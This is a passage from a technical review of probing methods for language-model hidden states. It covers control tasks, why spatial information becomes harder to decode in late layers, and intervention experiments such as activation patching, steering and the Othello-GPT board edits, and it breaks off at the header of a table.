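*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures what the probe contributes by comparing its accuracy at identifying parts of speech with its accuracy on a control task. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary has a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. The paper calls the gap between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity.

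A linear probe and a small neural network were almost equally accurate on parts of speech, at 97.2% and 97.3%. On the random labels, the linear probe scored 71.2% and the network 92.8%, so the network's accuracy on parts of speech is much weaker evidence about what the hidden states encode. The gap between a probe's two scores is called its selectivity. Dropout, a common method for preventing overfitting, did not reliably increase it. Shrinking the network's middle layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on parts of speech by only 0.1 points.

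The control also changed which layer looked better. The model was ELMo, an older language model that is not a transformer:

| Layer of ELMo | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Layer 1 has the higher accuracy, but Hewitt and Liang suggest that this may be because word identity is easier to read there. Similarly, if individual names or relation words are harder to recognise in late layers, a spatial probe that relies on them will do worse there, whether or not the information about position has faded.

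*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because their random labels make an unnatural task, in which "love" would always be a noun or always a verb and the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own method scored 74% on the random labels, which would make it the least selective of the methods compared, although another test had suggested the opposite. It questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be described using the hidden states. This measure reflects the effort of extracting the labels as well as the final accuracy, and depends less on the probe's settings.

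Spatial data pose another difficulty, because Hewitt and Liang's control relies on the same words occurring in both the training and the test texts, whereas every item in An and colleagues' tasks has its own arrangement of objects. A probe trained on shuffled positions would fail on new items however much it had memorised, so its failure would be weak evidence that the real probe reads a map. When Huq and colleagues shuffled the labels, their probe's accuracy fell to 33%, which is exactly chance. That result makes a flaw in the testing procedure unlikely, but it doesn't show what information the real probe uses.

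A partial shuffle can be more informative. Merzouk and colleagues trained one control probe on targets shuffled only within each answer, so that it could learn how long an answer was but not how far the model had got. On Llama-3.1-8B, its average error was 67.6 tokens, against 34.5 for the real probe and 70.2 for always guessing the median. Almost all of the real probe's advantage over guessing the median therefore came from tracking progress through the answer. The same method would suit real-world geography, with the coordinates of places shuffled within each country and the probe refitted at every layer. The gap between the real and control probes' scores would show how much of the score at each layer comes from location within countries.

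The training and test items also have to be properly separate. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, probed many tokens from each piece of written reasoning. They put all of a question's tokens in either the training set or the test set, because hidden states from the same piece of reasoning resemble one another. A spatial study that uses several sentences about one city, or several moves from one game, needs the same precaution.

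Repeating the analysis shows how much of a curve is due to chance in fitting the probe. Merzouk and colleagues trained their main probes three times from different random starting points, and the average error changed by less than one token. Ridge regression always gives the same weights for the same data, so repeating it is useful only with a new split of the items or, if the problems are generated, a new set of problems.

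More data for problems like An and colleagues' would be quick to collect, because a program generates the items and running 2,000 of them through a model took 10 to 15 minutes. At that rate, 20,000 training items would take about two hours for each task and language. Another 2,000 test items would take at most 15 minutes and would cut the standard error of an R² of 0.37 from 0.05 to less than 0.02 at every layer.

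## Why would readable spatial information fall near the output?

The last layers probably fill the hidden state with information that helps choose the next token, so a probe has more trouble picking out a position that no longer matters. The position can probably still be recovered in principle, because the final hidden state almost always identifies the whole prompt. It is less clear whether the late layers partly cancel the position or only add other information that obscures it.

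### Loss, movement and harder reading

That processing can't add information about the input follows from a theorem called the data processing inequality, which Alain and Bengio apply to a network's layers. Let $X$ be the position, $Y$ all the hidden states after one layer, and $Z$ all the hidden states after the next. Then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. A rising score therefore reflects only movement between tokens or easier reading.

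*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) calls the theorem unintuitive in practice, because processing noisy data can make it more useful. The paper proposes a measure of information for an observer who has learned from a limited set of examples, and this measure can grow from layer to layer. A probe's score is closer to this measure than to $I$.

A falling score could mean that spatial information has been lost, has moved to another token, or has become harder to read. Movement can't be the whole explanation, because attention copies information without removing the original. For the score to fall at the original token, a later layer must also change what is stored there.

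Spatial information probably remains in the final hidden state even if it becomes harder to read. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts almost never give the same final hidden state at the last token. The proof covers models with smooth activation functions, random starting weights and any finite number of ordinary training steps. Some weight settings are exceptions, but the probability that training reaches one is zero. In An and colleagues' tasks the prompt determines the position, so a hidden state that identifies the prompt also determines the position.

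Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for exceptions in trained models by comparing the last-token hidden states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs. They found no two that were identical at any layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two prompts was 0.001 at the first layer, 0.129 halfway through and 0.620 at the last layer. This increase doesn't show that prompts become easier to tell apart, since hidden-state vectors also tend to get longer with depth.

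Nikolaou and colleagues then reconstructed prompts from hidden states. Their algorithm tries vocabulary tokens one at a time until the model produces the observed hidden state, then moves on to the next position. It recovered every token of 100 prompts from GPT-2 Small's hidden states, but it needs the hidden state of every token in the prompt. Recovering the prompt from the last token's hidden state alone is possible in principle, but they have no efficient method for it. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise treats recovery from GPT-2's last layer as a problem with one correct answer that is hard to compute.

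Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that missing information is not the reason a probe fails. This is strictly correct but has little bearing on a late decline, because the theorem allows the difference between two positions to be extremely small. A difference that only an exhaustive search can detect is of no use to a probe or to the rest of the model.

Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, tested how well a linear decoder could reconstruct the input of each convolutional layer in image networks from that layer's output. Among layers that combine neighbouring pixels, R² fell from about 1.0 at the first to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the last in seven of nine networks. How much a layer had to compress its input generally predicted R² better than depth did. Some layers in ResNet-50, for example, reduce 1,152 numbers to 128. A transformer's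 hidden state has the same number of entries after every layer, so this kind of compression does not force the last layers to discard a position.

### Reasons and mechanisms

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The last layers favour what the next token needs | The decline shrinks when the next token depends on the position |
| The model converts the position into an answer or a move | The answer becomes readable as the position fades |
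| A later layer cancels the position | Moving an object changes the hidden state less than it did in earlier layers |
| New information interferes with the position | Moving an object changes the hidden state as much as before, but unrelated variation has grown |
| The position takes a nonlinear form | A nonlinear probe shows no decline |

Some of these explanations are compatible. A model may have no further use for a position because predicting the next token doesn't require it, or because the model has already worked out the answer. That can explain why the position is no longer needed, but not how it becomes unreadable. Information in the residual stream stays there by default, so the late layers have to cancel the position, interfere with it or change its form.

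An and colleagues see the decline as a weakness. They call the spatial representations fragile and transient, contrast them with animals' cognitive maps, and suggest that models need to preserve spatial information better across processing stages. But if a model has already used the position to choose a letter, carrying the coordinates to the last layer wouldn't improve its answer. Qwen's many wrong answers could equally come from errors in working out the position.

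### How interference lowers R²

Suppose a probe reads a position along one direction in the hidden state. The position varies along that direction with a variance of 1, and unrelated information varies along it independently with a variance of 0.25. The best prediction then has

$$R^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the position}}{\text{variance of the position} + \text{variance of the interference}} = \frac{1}{1 + 0.25} = 0.80$$

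If later layers add more unrelated information along the same direction and raise the unrelated variance to 1.25, R² falls to 1/2.25, or 0.44, even though the position information hasn't changed.

A probe with access to the rest of the hidden state can often undo this. If another direction contains only the interference, a linear probe can subtract it and get an R² of 1. If that direction also has noise, the subtraction is imperfect. R² recovers to 0.83 with a noise variance of 0.25, and to 0.62 with a variance of 1.25.

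One new component therefore does little harm to a probe fitted separately at each layer. Unless the component points in exactly the same direction as the position, part of the position's direction is perpendicular to it, and the probe can read the position there. Thousands of weak components are harder to handle because the probe has to learn to avoid all of them from its training items, which is difficult with as few items as An and colleagues had. If the components fill every available direction, even unlimited training data won't fully remove the interference.

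Partial cancellation can produce exactly the same score:

| | Size of the position signal | Variance of the interference | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer | 1 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Late layer, more interference | 1 | 1.25 | 0.44 |
| Late layer, partial cancellation | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.44 |

A curve of R² can't distinguish the last two rows, but researchers could tell them apart by applying the middle layer's probe to the late layer without refitting it, then plotting its output against the true position. Interference leaves the slope the same but scatters the points more widely, while cancellation lowers the slope to 45% of its earlier value. The slope could also drop because the model encodes position along a different direction in the late layer, but then a newly fitted probe would still do well.

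The Manhattan taxi model is the best spatial example of harmless interference. In its deep layers, a linear probe stayed accurate although nearest-centroid decoding did not.

### How much position does the next token need?

If the last layers favour information used to predict the next token, the size of the decline should depend on how much that information reveals about the position. An and colleagues' prompts are an extreme case because their program shuffles the four options, which makes the letter of the correct answer unrelated to the position. A hidden state that contained only the letter would give an R² of 0.

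In other experiments, the information needed to predict the next token reveals much more about location. In its late layers, a random-walk model on a 4×4 grid groups squares by their available moves, and those moves predict the coordinates with an R² of about 0.9. For real places, the next word often depends on the country, and the country alone predicts the coordinates with an R² of 0.96 or more. The published curves fit this pattern, falling sharply for An and colleagues' instruction-tuned Qwen model and levelling off in the other two cases. But these experiments also differ in their models, readout tokens and amount of probe training data.

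An and colleagues' doubtful result for the base model may not fit this explanation. The best layer was 31. If that is the model's last layer, spatial information did not decline late even though the model chose the same kind of letter, so the demands of the next token can't be the whole explanation.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that GPT-OSS-20B transforms its map of the grid to compute other features rather than preserving it for predicting the next token. Their comparison of hidden states before and after the written reasoning fits this, but it compares tokens rather than layers. The evidence would be stronger if the chosen move became easier to decode at the same layers where the map became harder to decode.

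Conversion doesn't have to destroy the position, however, since the Manhattan model kept its exact position readable while the legal moves became clearer.

### Middle layers on other tasks

Late declines also occur on tasks unrelated to space. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) used each layer's hidden states to represent texts in 32 tasks, such as classifying texts or grouping them by topic. Some intermediate layer outperformed the last layer on nearly every task, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often around the middle.

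The gaps in *Does Representation Matter?* (2024), an earlier paper by Skean, Arefin and colleagues, are modest:

| Model | Average score, last layer | Average score, best layer |
|---|---|---|
| LLM2Vec 8B, adapted from a language model for comparing texts | 64.7% | 66.8% |
| Pythia 410M | 49.8% | 53.3% |
| Mamba 130M, not a transformer | 46.9% | 50.9% |

Choosing the best of many layers slightly inflates the right-hand column. Even without correcting for this, a general loss of two to four points in the last layer is much too small to explain a collapse in spatial R².

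Skean and colleagues explain the advantage of middle layers as a balance between keeping useful information and discarding noise. Their main measure of compression is prompt entropy, which describes how widely the hidden states of a prompt's tokens spread over different directions. If $p_i$ is the share of the total squared size that lies along direction $i$, the version they normally use is

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

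With four equal shares, $e^S$ is 4, so the tokens effectively use four directions. With shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, $e^S$ is about 1.2.

They used six other measures. Dataset entropy applies the same formula to the averages of different prompts, and effective rank is a related count of directions. Curvature measures how sharply the path from one token to the next turns. InfoNCE, LiDAR and DiME test whether a prompt keeps a similar representation after small changes such as swapped characters. In Pythia 410M, all the measures were strongly related to how well a layer did on the tasks.

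Entropy can fall without any loss of information. Suppose four directions each have a squared size of 1, and a layer adds a large component that raises one of them to 97. Their shares of the total become 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and the effective number of directions drops from 4 to 1.2. A linear probe could still read the other three directions as well as before.

Compression is also a poor explanation for a decline near the output. In Pythia, entropy is lowest (compression is strongest) in the middle layers, where Skean and colleagues found the best representations. Mamba's entropy changes much less with depth, yet its best layer outperformed its last by slightly more than Pythia's did. A model's intermediate layers can evidently be better than its last without strong compression in the middle.

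Their comparison of image models suggests that the training goal matters. In AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image, accuracy at recognising objects peaked in intermediate layers, but in four image transformers with other training goals it kept rising towards the last layer. Training a model to predict the next piece of its input may therefore leave the last layers with a less general description of that input, although AIM is only one model.

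### Word identity fades and partly returns

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (June 2026) reported a more complicated curve for word identity. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues fitted linear probes to identify a token from its own hidden state in base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, and in two models for comparing texts. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers, fell to its lowest around the middle, partly recovered in later layers, and fell again near the end.

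The recovery shows that a linear probe can fail while the information is still there. In a model that reads from left to right, the only source for a new token's identity is the hidden state at that token, because earlier tokens can help predict the identity but can't determine it. If the identity becomes readable again in a later layer, the hidden states in the middle layers must have contained it in a form that the probe couldn't read well. A late fall in a spatial probe's score could have the same cause, but there would be no later layers in which the score could recover.

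Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, found a similar return in Pythia-12B. They trained each sparse autoencoder on the hidden states of a single layer, then applied it to all 36 layers. Features learned from the first layers were very active in those layers, dropped sharply in the middle, and partly recovered towards the end, especially in the last layer. The measure is coarse, because each autoencoder activates exactly one of its 512 features for each text. Applying the same autoencoder to every layer also tests whether the feature directions stay the same, rather than whether the information is still present.

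Rizwan and colleagues disagree with Skean and colleagues about which layers are best. On classification and retrieval tasks, scores rose at first, dipped around 40% to 60% of the way through the model, and usually peaked in the last few layers, though not always in the final one. The dip coincides with low entropy, where Skean and colleagues expect the strongest representations. The two groups tested different models, which may explain part of the disagreement. In the instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, the peaks for described positions came at 68% to 81% of the depth, which fits Rizwan and colleagues' pattern better than a peak in the middle.

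They also tested whether a sentence's hidden state was closer to that of a paraphrase than to that of a sentence with similar words but a different meaning. Even the models trained to compare meanings struggled when only an attribute or a relation changed, including spatial relations. Shared words can account for so much of the similarity between two hidden states that changing a relation barely affects it. Unlike a fitted probe, this similarity measure can't filter out the interference from shared words.

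### Four stages from words to predictions

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) proposes that language models work in four overlapping stages. The model first combines word fragments into words and names, then builds up features of the text, then turns those features into candidate next tokens, and finally sharpens the prediction. The paper suggests that the last stage removes obsolete features that would add noise. If so, models cancel some features as a normal part of processing text.

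Part of their evidence comes from deleting single layers or swapping neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Either change did little damage in the middle layers, but deleting the first layer ruined the predictions. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia but not in GPT-2. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) provides independent evidence for the first stage. It traces the assembly of English words in Llama-2-7B to layer 1, where attention brings in a signal from a word's earlier fragments and the feed-forward block combines it with the last fragment.

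To study the later stages, Lad and colleagues classified feed-forward neurons by their effect on the next-token scores. Prediction neurons strongly raise the scores of a few tokens, and suppression neurons strongly lower them. Across 11 models, prediction neurons appeared around the middle layers, were most common about 85% of the way through the network, and then became rarer. Suppression neurons were most common in the final few layers, where the feed-forward blocks also made their largest additions to the residual stream.

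This timing fits the late decline in An and colleagues' Qwen model, since object positions are easiest to read there shortly before prediction neurons reach their maximum. The mechanism is less certain, because a neuron that lowers the score of the word "north" doesn't necessarily cancel the representation of an object's position. Lad and colleagues suggest other possible roles for such neurons, such as ruling out invalid tokens or reducing the model's confidence. Large additions in the last layers could also interfere with a position without cancelling any of it.

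Real-world coordinates and dates are evidence against the idea that late layers routinely remove features that have served their purpose, since these would probably fade too. The best available comparison is Pythia-2.8B, one of the models that Lad and colleagues examined. Its dates were still fully readable at layer 28 of 32, or 88% of the way up. However, suppression neurons dominate mainly after that point, so the existing scores stop just before the layers most relevant to this question.

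All of these studies suggest that the end of a language model differs from the layers just before it. Information about word identity fades there for a second time, the last layer is rarely the best summary of a text, and in Pythia-12B the hidden states of the last layer differ from those of layers 4 to 35. A decline in spatial information confined to the last few layers would be one case of this wider change, but a decline that starts much earlier would need another explanation.

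### Experiments that separate the explanations

Yang and colleagues used nonlinear probes when they found the late decline in viewer heading, as did Arghal and colleagues for the grid map. The information in those models is therefore unlikely to have simply changed into another form that a small neural network can easily read. An and colleagues used only linear probes and acknowledge that they could have missed nonlinear structure. *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023), which tested speech models, attributes the mid-layer peak that linear probes often show to the probes' limited capacity.

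A linear probe is still more relevant at the last layer. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) argues that a probe should measure how much information a component of the model could use. After the last layer, the model only rescales the hidden state and takes weighted sums of its entries to score the next token. If only a nonlinear probe found the position there, the position would be present, but the output step could make little use of it. Nonlinear probes are more informative about what the model could use in the middle layers, where feed-forward blocks can still process the hidden state.

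Probing several tokens would show whether the decline is specific to the answer. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the heading faded at the end of each turn instruction, before the model had a question to answer, so conversion into a final answer can't explain that decline. For An and colleagues' prompts, researchers could compare the last token with the last mention of the object in question. If spatial information levelled off at the object's name but faded at the last token, that would suggest that choosing the answer letter causes the decline. If it faded at both, that would suggest the cause is something the late layers do to every token.

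The most direct test of the next token's role would use the same description with different endings, which could ask for the letter of an option, ask for the coordinates, or change the subject. If the last layers favour information needed to predict the next token, the position should stay readable when the ending asks for coordinates and fade in the other two cases. Results with real places hint at this, since asking for the location helped in Decoupes and Guille's last-layer tests but hardly at all in Gurnee and Tegmark's, although the two teams used different models and place names.

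Researchers could test for cancellation using the deletion method from Lad and colleagues. They would remove one late layer at a time, let the remaining layers run, and fit new probes to the final hidden state. If a single layer cancels the position, removing that layer should restore much of the probe score, and removing its neighbours should not. If many layers interfere with the position, each deletion would improve the score slightly. The test would work less well if several layers cancelled the position together, or if later layers changed their own output in response to the deletion.

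## Does the model use the position where the probe finds it?

Language models use some of the spatial information that probes find, but few experiments show at which layer. Editing Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board changes its moves almost exactly as the rules require, and edits to other models affect their answers about places, dates and relations. Most of these experiments changed a single layer, or several at once, without comparing layers. An and colleagues did compare them, but left out details needed to interpret the comparison.

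A hidden state can contain information that no later step uses, so a probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the position. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, found an example in small language models trained to play tic-tac-toe. They showed the models boards that can't occur in a real game. Probes distinguished these from legal boards perfectly at every layer, yet the models suggested ordinary moves, as they did on legal boards. The models had never seen such boards in training, so nothing in training taught them to respond differently.

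### Three ways to intervene

One method, activation patching, copies hidden states from one run into another. Suppose two prompts are identical except that one moves a point 2 units left and the other moves it 2 units right. A researcher saves the hidden states after layer 15 of the "right" run, puts one or more of them into the "left" run, and runs the remaining layers. If the answer changes to the one for "right", the copied states contained the information that changed it.

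Steering adds a direction to a hidden state and leaves the rest of it alone:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ might be the average hidden state for sentences with "above" minus the average for sentences with "below", and $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the model now answers "above" for a cup that the prompt places below a table, the direction influences the answer.

Ablation switches off a component, such as a neuron (a single unit in a feed-forward block), usually by setting its output to zero. If a model predicts "Europe" less well without a certain neuron, that neuron was contributing to the prediction.

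Information about one variable is often spread over many neurons, so researchers also look for better units with a sparse autoencoder, like the one that isolated connections in the maze solvers. It rebuilds each hidden state from a few directions in a long list:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is how active the feature is, and $b$ is a constant. Training penalises activity, so nearly all the $f_i$ are zero for any given token. One feature might be active only for positions far to the left. A researcher can switch it off by setting its $f_i$ to zero and putting the rebuilt hidden state back into the model.

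### Copying positions in Qwen

An and colleagues copied hidden states between runs to test program execution, the task in which a point goes through a series of moves. They changed one operation in a prompt, such as "move left" to "move right", and kept pairs whose final positions were 3 to 10 units apart. Copying had the strongest effect in layers 14 to 18 and very little effect in the final layers. Their table and text give different best layers for the probe (20 or about 16), so it is unclear whether the layers where copying had the most effect come before the probe's peak or include it.

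They don't state which tokens' hidden states they copied. That choice can determine how the effect changes with depth, regardless of how the model uses positions. If the prompts differ in a single token and the researcher copies whole hidden states, the results at the two ends of the model must be those shown in the table.

| Hidden states copied | Effect before layer 1 | Effect after the last layer |
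|---|---|---|
| All tokens | Complete | Complete |
| Only the changed word | Complete | None |
| Only the last token | None | Complete |
| Only a token between these two | None | None |

Before layer 1, the changed word is the only token that differs between the runs, so copying its state from one run to the other is the same as editing the prompt. After the last layer, only the last token affects the answer, so copying its state reproduces the other run's answer exactly. Copying the state of a token between these two can change the answer only in the middle layers, after the information has reached that token and before attention has finished moving it to later tokens.

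Of these options, only copying at a token in between would naturally produce the pattern that An and colleagues report. If they copied whole states at the last token, the effect at the last layer should have been complete, but they report a minimal one. They call the copied states "counterfactual spatial states", so they may instead have copied only the part of the state that represents position.

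A partial copy can fail to change the answer in the last layers even if the position is still there. After rescaling, the output step only takes fixed weighted sums, and because the program shuffles the options, no fixed weights can turn a position such as (2, 3, 1) into the right letter. The model has to compare the position with the options, which takes attention and further processing. Once it has done so, changing the position no longer changes the answer. The weak effect in the final layers therefore isn't evidence that the position has disappeared from them.

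Late interventions can also succeed by changing the model's answer directly, without affecting the judgement that led to it. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), which tests whether video-language models register that they have enough evidence to answer, rules out intervening in late layers because the letter of the model's answer was almost perfectly readable there.

The measures of success add to the uncertainty. An and colleagues list how much the probabilities of the possible answers changed and whether the most likely answer changed, but random damage to a hidden state would increase both. To show that the model used the copied position, they would need to report how often it switched to the answer matching that position at each layer, compared with unrelated copies. They give no numbers by layer, and their figure for the interventions shows how much the hidden states changed, compared with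 changes to random features, but not the answers.

### Removing spatial features from Qwen

An and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders and found that 3% to 5% of the features were spatially selective. Some responded to compass directions, others to ranges of coordinates. Removing the top spatial features reduced accuracy by 29% on the heading task and 14.5% on program execution, while removing non-spatial features had a negligible effect.

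The figure for heading must be a relative loss, not a drop in percentage points, because the instruction-tuned Qwen model got only 26% to 28% of those questions right to begin with. For example, it could have fallen from 56 correct answers out of 200 to about 40. Guessing would give 50 on average, so the model went from slightly above chance to below it.

Both scores are compatible with guessing. A guessing model's score has a standard deviation of about 6 correct answers out of 200. If the model guesses afresh in each of two tests, the scores differ by 16 or more about one time in fifteen. An and colleagues also tried removing different numbers of features, which makes a large drop by chance more likely. Since their probes found almost no information about heading at any layer, guessing is a more natural explanation than heading information that the probes missed.

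Accuracy could also fall because the removed feature represents a word in the prompt, even if the model never computed a heading. Each autoencoder was trained at the layer where the probe for that task did best. For heading, this was layer 9 in English and layer 0 in Chinese and Arabic, although the scores there were no better than guessing the mean. Hidden states at layer 0 combine little or no information across tokens, so a feature for "north" would probably just respond to the word. Removing it would keep the starting direction, or one of the options, from reaching later layers.

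The result for program execution is more convincing because the model started well above chance. Its accuracy in English fell from 62% to 47.5% if the loss is in percentage points, or to 53% if it is relative. But An and colleagues ranked features by multiplying each one's activity by a gradient to estimate how much removing it would change a chosen output. If that output was the answer, they selected the features whose removal was most likely to lower accuracy, whether or not those features represented a position. A fair comparison would remove non-spatial features with equally high estimates.

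*Decodability is Not Causality* ranked the same features on true-or-false questions by how much a probe relied on them and by how strongly they affected the model's answer. The two rankings overlapped only weakly. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed the answer far more often than removing the same number of random features. Removing features that only the probe relied on disrupted the probe but did not change the answer.

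The autoencoders may also be unreliable. Each one for Qwen had 114,688 features but learned from only 300,000 to 420,000 tokens, about three per feature, all from the task's own prompts. Nagar and Tan trained theirs on general text because earlier work had found that autoencoders trained on narrow material produce neat features that reflect the material more than the model. Training also ended after 300 to 400 steps, although the learning rate was set to increase over the first 1,000.

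This also weakens the finding that different spatial tasks share only 12% to 18% of their features, which An and colleagues interpret as a sign of separate representations. If each task had its own autoencoder, trained on different prompts and sometimes at a different layer, the overlap would probably be low even if the model represented space the same way for every task.

### Flipping discs in Othello-GPT

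The Othello experiments give much clearer evidence, because the rules determine exactly how the output should change. Li and colleagues took a position from a game and adjusted the model's hidden state at the latest move in small steps until the nonlinear probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed.

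The average fell from 2.68 errors without any edit to 0.12 with edits starting at layer 4 and repeated at every later layer. The method worked equally well on 1,000 boards that no legal game could reach, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model can't have seen those boards in training, so it must be applying something like the rules to the edited board.

Nanda and colleagues got a similar result with steering, a much simpler method. When they added the linear probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" at every layer, the average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the direction for "empty" erased a disc, with 0.02 errors. Subtracting the direction for "just flipped" had a weaker effect, reducing errors from 1.69 to 0.49.

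When the test was repeated in the second half of the game, where legal moves sometimes become readable before the full board does, errors still fell from 1.99 to 0.11. The model therefore uses the board at that stage too, even if it also has a shortcut.

Both teams had to edit several layers. In one example, Li and colleagues flipped a disc at one layer, but at the next layer the probe decoded the original colour again. They had edited only the latest token, so attention could still bring in unedited information from earlier moves. The disc kept its new colour only after repeated edits. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model may also use information that earlier layers left in the residual stream, or may partly repair its own computation.

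The edits worked best when they started at layer 4, although the nonlinear probe was most accurate at layer 7. Starting earlier worked less well, probably because the probe was less accurate there and guided the edits poorly. Starting at the deepest layers also worked less well, even though the probe's reading of the board did change after the edits. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model having few layers left to work out new moves. This is direct evidence that a probe can read the board in a model's last layers even when the model can no longer make full use of it.

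### Shifting dates and cities

For real-world dates, Gurnee and Tegmark looked for neurons with weights similar to their probe's direction. The activity of one neuron in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model prompts that stated a work's title and creator and ended with "was written in 19", then held the neuron at a range of fixed values. Fixing this one neuron changed the decade the model predicted in all three of their examples (a song, a film and a book).

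They also set four neurons to zero, one at a time, and listed the ten positions in a set of Wikipedia articles where each change hurt next-token prediction most. For one neuron in layer 20, the next word at seven of the ten positions was "Europe", "Western" or "Southern", in phrases about parts of Europe. In the worst case, the probability of "Europe" fell to about a seventh of its original value. Another neuron in the same layer mainly affected the prediction of codes for tropical climates.

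The lists for the two time neurons are harder to interpret. For the neuron in layer 19, only two of the ten tokens were digits of a year, and most of the others were parts of titles. A date can help predict which album a single came from, so the neuron could still help represent time. But any neuron would have ten worst cases, and Gurnee and Tegmark don't list them for randomly chosen neurons for comparison.

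Chen and colleagues edited the location of cities in GPT-Neo by changing the hidden state at the last token of the city's name after layer 12. They used prompts such as "Paris is located in the country of", with the administrative district added to the city's name. Eighty small steps that moved the probe's prediction closer to the city's true location raised the model's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Eighty steps in the opposite direction lowered it by 50 points, to almost zero.

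They suggest that the model was already close to its best performance, so more accurate locations could add little. That may be true, but the two edits also differ in size. For a linear probe and squared error, each step away from the true location multiplies the error by the same factor. If that factor were 1.05, the error would be about 50 times as large after 80 steps, and the predicted location could be far outside the range of real longitudes. Steps towards the true location get smaller as the error shrinks. The collapse could therefore come from pushing the hidden state far outside its normal range. They don't report a control for this test that uses a random change of the same size.

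In a more specific test, Chen and colleagues edited layer 12 to move Tokyo to Buenos Aires. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose, and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, though not by enough to change the top choice. We would expect this pattern if the edit changed the location. However, the scores came from a classifier they had trained on the last layer's hidden states, not from the model's own next-word predictions. The test shows that a change of location at layer 12 carries through to the last layer, where a classifier can read it, but not that the model's answer depends on that location.

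### Steering "above" and "behind"

Tehenan and colleagues steered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at the last token before it answered a question about the direction of an object. They counted a success when the answer named the relation they had added. Steering succeeded in 446 of 600 cases, or 74.3%, but the rate varied greatly between relations:

| Relation added | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Above | 100% |
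| Below | 100% |
| Left | 100% |
| Right | 79% |
| In front | 62% |
| Behind | 5% |

They suggest that "in front of" is harder to steer because it consists of several tokens, but this doesn't explain why "behind", a single word, did worst. A more likely reason is that the directions came from the small space that PCA keeps. In the full hidden states, "in front" and "behind" were far from opposite, so the PCA directions may have captured little of what the model uses to distinguish "behind".

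The test also can't show whether the added direction changed the object's position in the model's representation or only made the word "above" more likely. The direction came from sentences containing "above", and success meant that the model wrote "above". To distinguish the two, researchers could add the direction and then ask the model which of the two objects is higher, so that the right answer would be the name of an object.

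Tehenan and colleagues steered the model at selected layers but report success only by spatial relation, not by layer. Their probes also scored perfectly at all three layers they report, so neither result shows whether one layer matters more than another.

### Readable layers and effective layers

Studies of other variables have compared the two kinds of layer more directly. Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, tested whether Llama-3.3-70B represents how expert its conversation partner is. A probe read this best at layer 8 of 80, with 79% accuracy, and was close to chance by layer 40. They then took the difference between the hidden states of two conversations with different partners, added it at one layer, and measured the effect at the last layer:

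$$E = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{target}}}{p_{\text{source}} - p_{\text{target}}}$$

Here $p$ is a probe's confidence that the partner has the same expertise as the partner in the source conversation. An effect of 0 means the change had no influence, and 1 means it had full influence. The effect was 0.01 at layer 8, 0.86 at layer 36, and above 0.90 from layer 40 onward.

Part of this rise is unavoidable, because adding the full difference turns one hidden state into the other, so the effect at the last layer has to be 1. The model may still use expertise at layer 8, despite the tiny effect there. Okamoto and Sarti changed only the position just before the reply, so later layers could still get the original information from the rest of the conversation, as probably happened with the single edit in Othello-GPT.

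Tokens can also affect the answer before a probe can easily read the relevant information from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count the objects in an image. Changing the object tokens in the middle layers could change the answer, even though they contained little readable information about the count. By the final layers, the count was easy to read from the same tokens, but changing them had no effect. The paper suggests that attention no longer passes information from these tokens to the one that produces the answer.

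*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found a similar order with vectors that make a language model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital. In an instruction-tuned Llama model, adding the vector worked best around layer 5, while the capital became readable only at layer 30. The two layers concern different things, since the vector represents the task and the capital is its result.

Sometimes a probe works equally well at every layer, so its accuracy can't show which layers the model uses. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on Chameleon-7B distinguished navigation problems from logic problems perfectly at all 32 layers, probably by recognising words such as "true" and "false". Interventions, however, had their largest effect at layer 5.

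| Variable | Model and number of layers | Easiest to read | Most effective to change |
|---|---|---|---|
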